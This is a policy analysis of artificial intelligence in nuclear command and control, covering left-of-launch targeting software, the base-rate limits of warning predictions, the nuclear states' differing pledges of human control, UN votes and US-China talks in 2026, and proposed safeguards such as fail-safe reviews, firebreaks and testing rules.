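The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* locates the danger in "left of launch" operations. These are attempts to stop a missile before it takes off, by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing the launcher. The magazine traces the term to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy. AI could help by finding the launchers and predicting when an enemy is about to fire.

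The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for a platform to support strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78 per cent) were accurate. The magazine doubts that this is good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. The figure is also weak evidence of how well the product would handle nuclear warnings, because a program can predict common events well and rare ones badly.

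Suppose that a program recognises 78 per cent of real launch preparations and correctly dismisses 78 per cent of harmless activity. If one in every 100 episodes it examines is a real preparation, the chance that its warning is right is

(0.78 × 0.01) / (0.78 × 0.01 + 0.22 × 0.99) ≈ 3.5 per cent.

A leader who mistook the program's accuracy for the chance of attack would put that chance at 78 per cent. In the hypothetical missile exchange, which counted only warheads fired back after a first strike as losses, striking first was the better choice if the chance of attack was above 26 per cent without submarines, or above 58 per cent with them. The leader would therefore see reason to strike first in both cases, although the correct chance was below both thresholds.

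Such a program might also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that their company's program had calmed one between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation.

Even if Scharre and Depp are right about the Pentagon's priorities, the magazine's worry could be justified. Washington may class a program that finds mobile launchers as conventional planning if the missiles aimed at them are conventional, but the state that owns the launchers would see a threat to its second strike. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, has called constant AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising for this reason. The magazine's evidence consists largely of contracts and commanders' statements, which show what the military wants more clearly than what it can do.

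### The little that is public about Russia and China

Kimball (2026) writes in an editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to bring AI into nuclear command, but he describes no Russian or Chinese system. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies, though he was talking about military decisions in general. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, told ChinaTalk that how each country brings AI into its military is "a well-kept secret".

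Accounts of Perimeter, which Russia says still works, describe sensors and fixed rules and don't mention modern AI. A country could therefore keep AI out of its nuclear forces and still have a dead-hand system.

### Seven promises in different words

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from all seven governments. Five of these governments are the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons.

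| State | Occasion | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | Joint paper with the US and Britain, August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
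| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
| China | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Human control over nuclear use is "a principle Pakistan supports" |

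These promises are political statements, which a government can change without breaking a treaty. Israel and North Korea have made no comparable promise, and North Korea already threatens an "automatic" strike in its law.

The American pledge ruled out something the Pentagon had no plan to do. An official commission on AI recommended such a pledge in 2021, and Chris McGuire proposed the idea in the White House the same year. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found it strange because they could not see why anybody would let a machine decide. By his account, the pledge got into the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 partly because those officials had bigger concerns.

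The wording of these commitments has narrowed in places. The joint paper and the review of 2022 both required human involvement in "all actions critical to" informing and executing a nuclear decision. The American report of 2026 kept the two verbs but dropped the quoted phrase, so a literal reader could conclude that one person somewhere in the process is enough. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation, and the Trump administration may have intended no change. An American declaration on military AI from 2023 entirely omits the nuclear commitment that was in its first draft.

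In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the rule that people have to take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A statute is harder to abandon than a speech, but this section is a statement of policy, and it doesn't cover how the president reaches the decision. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on human responsibility for military AI. Congress had not passed either by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

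The sentence that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed on 16 November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had worked for a couple of years to get it. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but he considered it a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting.

In its report, Russia promises strict oversight by its "highest military and political leadership", but Perimeter is meant for use when those leaders are dead. The promise is consistent with Perimeter if switching the system on beforehand counts as oversight and officers in the bunker supply the judgement. India's wording has softened slightly. In February 2026 its foreign secretary said that decisions "will" stay under human control. In October its delegate told a UN meeting that humans "should" take the decision (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop"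 AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

### Why governments that made the promise voted against it

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Mexico led the resolution, according to OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026). It demanded human control and oversight of those systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies that bar AI from starting a decision on nuclear use. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

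The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control of nuclear weapons, and Russia did so the following year.

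Their positions on related questions suggest that they had different reasons. The United States may have objected to the forum. When it opposed a new UN scientific panel on AI in February 2026, its representative argued that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). But America's European allies and Russia voted for that panel, so this objection probably does not explain all the votes. Britain and France did not join the five states that opposed a separate resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day. This suggests that they objected to the nuclear content. Russia had complained in 2024 that terms such as "meaningful human control" had no clear definition in international law.

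The text was also broader than most of the promises, because it covered the whole system of command, control and communications. Judging from the wording and the votes, a government may promise that a person will decide on a launch without wanting other states to examine everything that leads up to that decision.

The 2026 NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press noted in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). By Kimball's count, it was the third such failure in a row. Several governments restated their positions on human control in national reports to the conference, but the members did not turn them into a binding common rule.

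In December, 75 members of a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, called for full human control. According to a Telugu-language report, ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the meeting.

### Trump and Xi in the autumn of 2026

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". According to the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification, and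 compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals less likely to misread each other.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

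Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua was more general. It said Xi had urged the two countries to ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

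Bessent's version would be broader than the 2024 sentence, because it covers conventional attacks too. It is also less precise, since neither leader has explained which actions are "major". A side that ordered a cyberattack on a missile base might not consider it major.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that nobody would have to comply.

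### What human control leaves open

The effect of these promises depends on which wording a government follows.

| Use of AI | Human control of the decision (US and China, 2024) | Human involvement in informing and executing it (US, Britain and France, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| A program decides to launch | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| A program carries out a leader's launch order without crews | Does not clearly cover it | Requires a person at each critical step |
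| A program judges whether a warning is real | Does not cover it | Requires a person to take part |
| A program writes and ranks the strike options | Does not cover it | Requires a person to take part |
| A program finds enemy missiles for a conventional attack | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |
| Faster warfare leaves leaders less time | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |

Even the broader wording is easy to satisfy when AI gives advice, since an officer who reads a program's ranking of options aloud to the president has taken part. A missile with a 15-minute flight leaves at most about eight minutes to brief the president and hear his choice. If a program offered five options and each took two minutes to check, nobody could check them all in that time. Automation bias would make it even easier to accept the top-ranked option.

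The narrower wording may not exclude even a fully automatic dead-hand system. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. A leader who approved a target list and switched on such a system during a crisis could claim to have selected the targets and authorised the attack, hours before anybody attacked. Critics would answer that the leader had only decided how to respond to a possible attack, and that a machine would determine whether one had occurred. The 2022 wording makes the leader's claim harder to defend, because confirming an attack is surely critical to carrying out the decision.

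*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds no shared understanding of "human in the loop", "human control" or related terms. Two governments could therefore make the same promise but run very different systems.

### Reviews, firebreaks and tests

A government can check its own forces without waiting for an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends fail-safe reviews, independent and periodic assessments of a state's safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of its nuclear systems. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that tests would reveal its faults. The organisation, which works to reduce nuclear risks, doubts that either assumption holds for AI.

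A review can trace where a program's output goes. If an AI-written intelligence summary reaches both the warning centre and the officer who briefs the president, for example, a reviewer could find that two apparently separate sources share the same error. Testing either office alone would miss this.

Finding the reviewers is harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Reviewers' independence matters as much as their knowledge, because a command may cut short the testing of its own plans, as Strategic Air Command did in 1961. A secret review also cannot reassure an enemy, because the enemy cannot see it.

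Kimball proposes "firebreaks", barriers that stop AI from taking a step towards nuclear use without human approval. Warning software, for instance, would have no physical connection to launch controls. This would prevent a false assessment from directly triggering a launch, but an officer could still pass the assessment on by telephone. Kimball would therefore also keep AI out of nuclear target selection, before and during a war. This would do more to address the problem of bad advice, but planners have used computers to match weapons with targets for decades, so states would have to agree on which software counts as AI.

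Testing rules would require evidence before a headquarters could rely on a program. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeated runs and tests of the whole system. Unlike a dead-hand system, advisory software can be tested on thousands of simulated crises. About 3,000 independent runs without a dangerous recommendation would rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. That result would apply only to crises like those in the test, and it might no longer hold after an update to the model.

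Rivals would still have trouble checking each other's compliance. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses how hard it is to verify international limits on AI and favours limits that states impose on themselves. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot detect which program ranks the targets. An inspector might have to read the software and see how it connects to the command network, and an enemy could use that knowledge to attack the network. The owner could also install a different version of the software the day after an inspection.

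Kimball considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them. He wants binding rules, independent audits and regular reports to an international group of experts. A government could describe its testing and safeguards to such a group without handing over its code, though it could also lie. Self-imposed limits benefit a state whatever its rivals do, since a mistaken launch would bring retaliation. This argument is weaker for AI that speeds up conventional war, where a commander may fear losing the battle through restraint.

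The channel for AI incidents could help one side explain quickly after a malfunction that it did not mean to attack. But the message has to reach the officers watching the screens, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never did.

Unlike any of these measures, Kimball's proposal to abandon plans for prompt retaliation would give a leader more time to decide. A president who did not intend to fire before the warheads landed could wait for better information. The United States could rely on submarines at sea for its second strike, though it might lose its land-based missiles in the attack. Russia would be taking a greater risk because it keeps less of its deterrent at sea.
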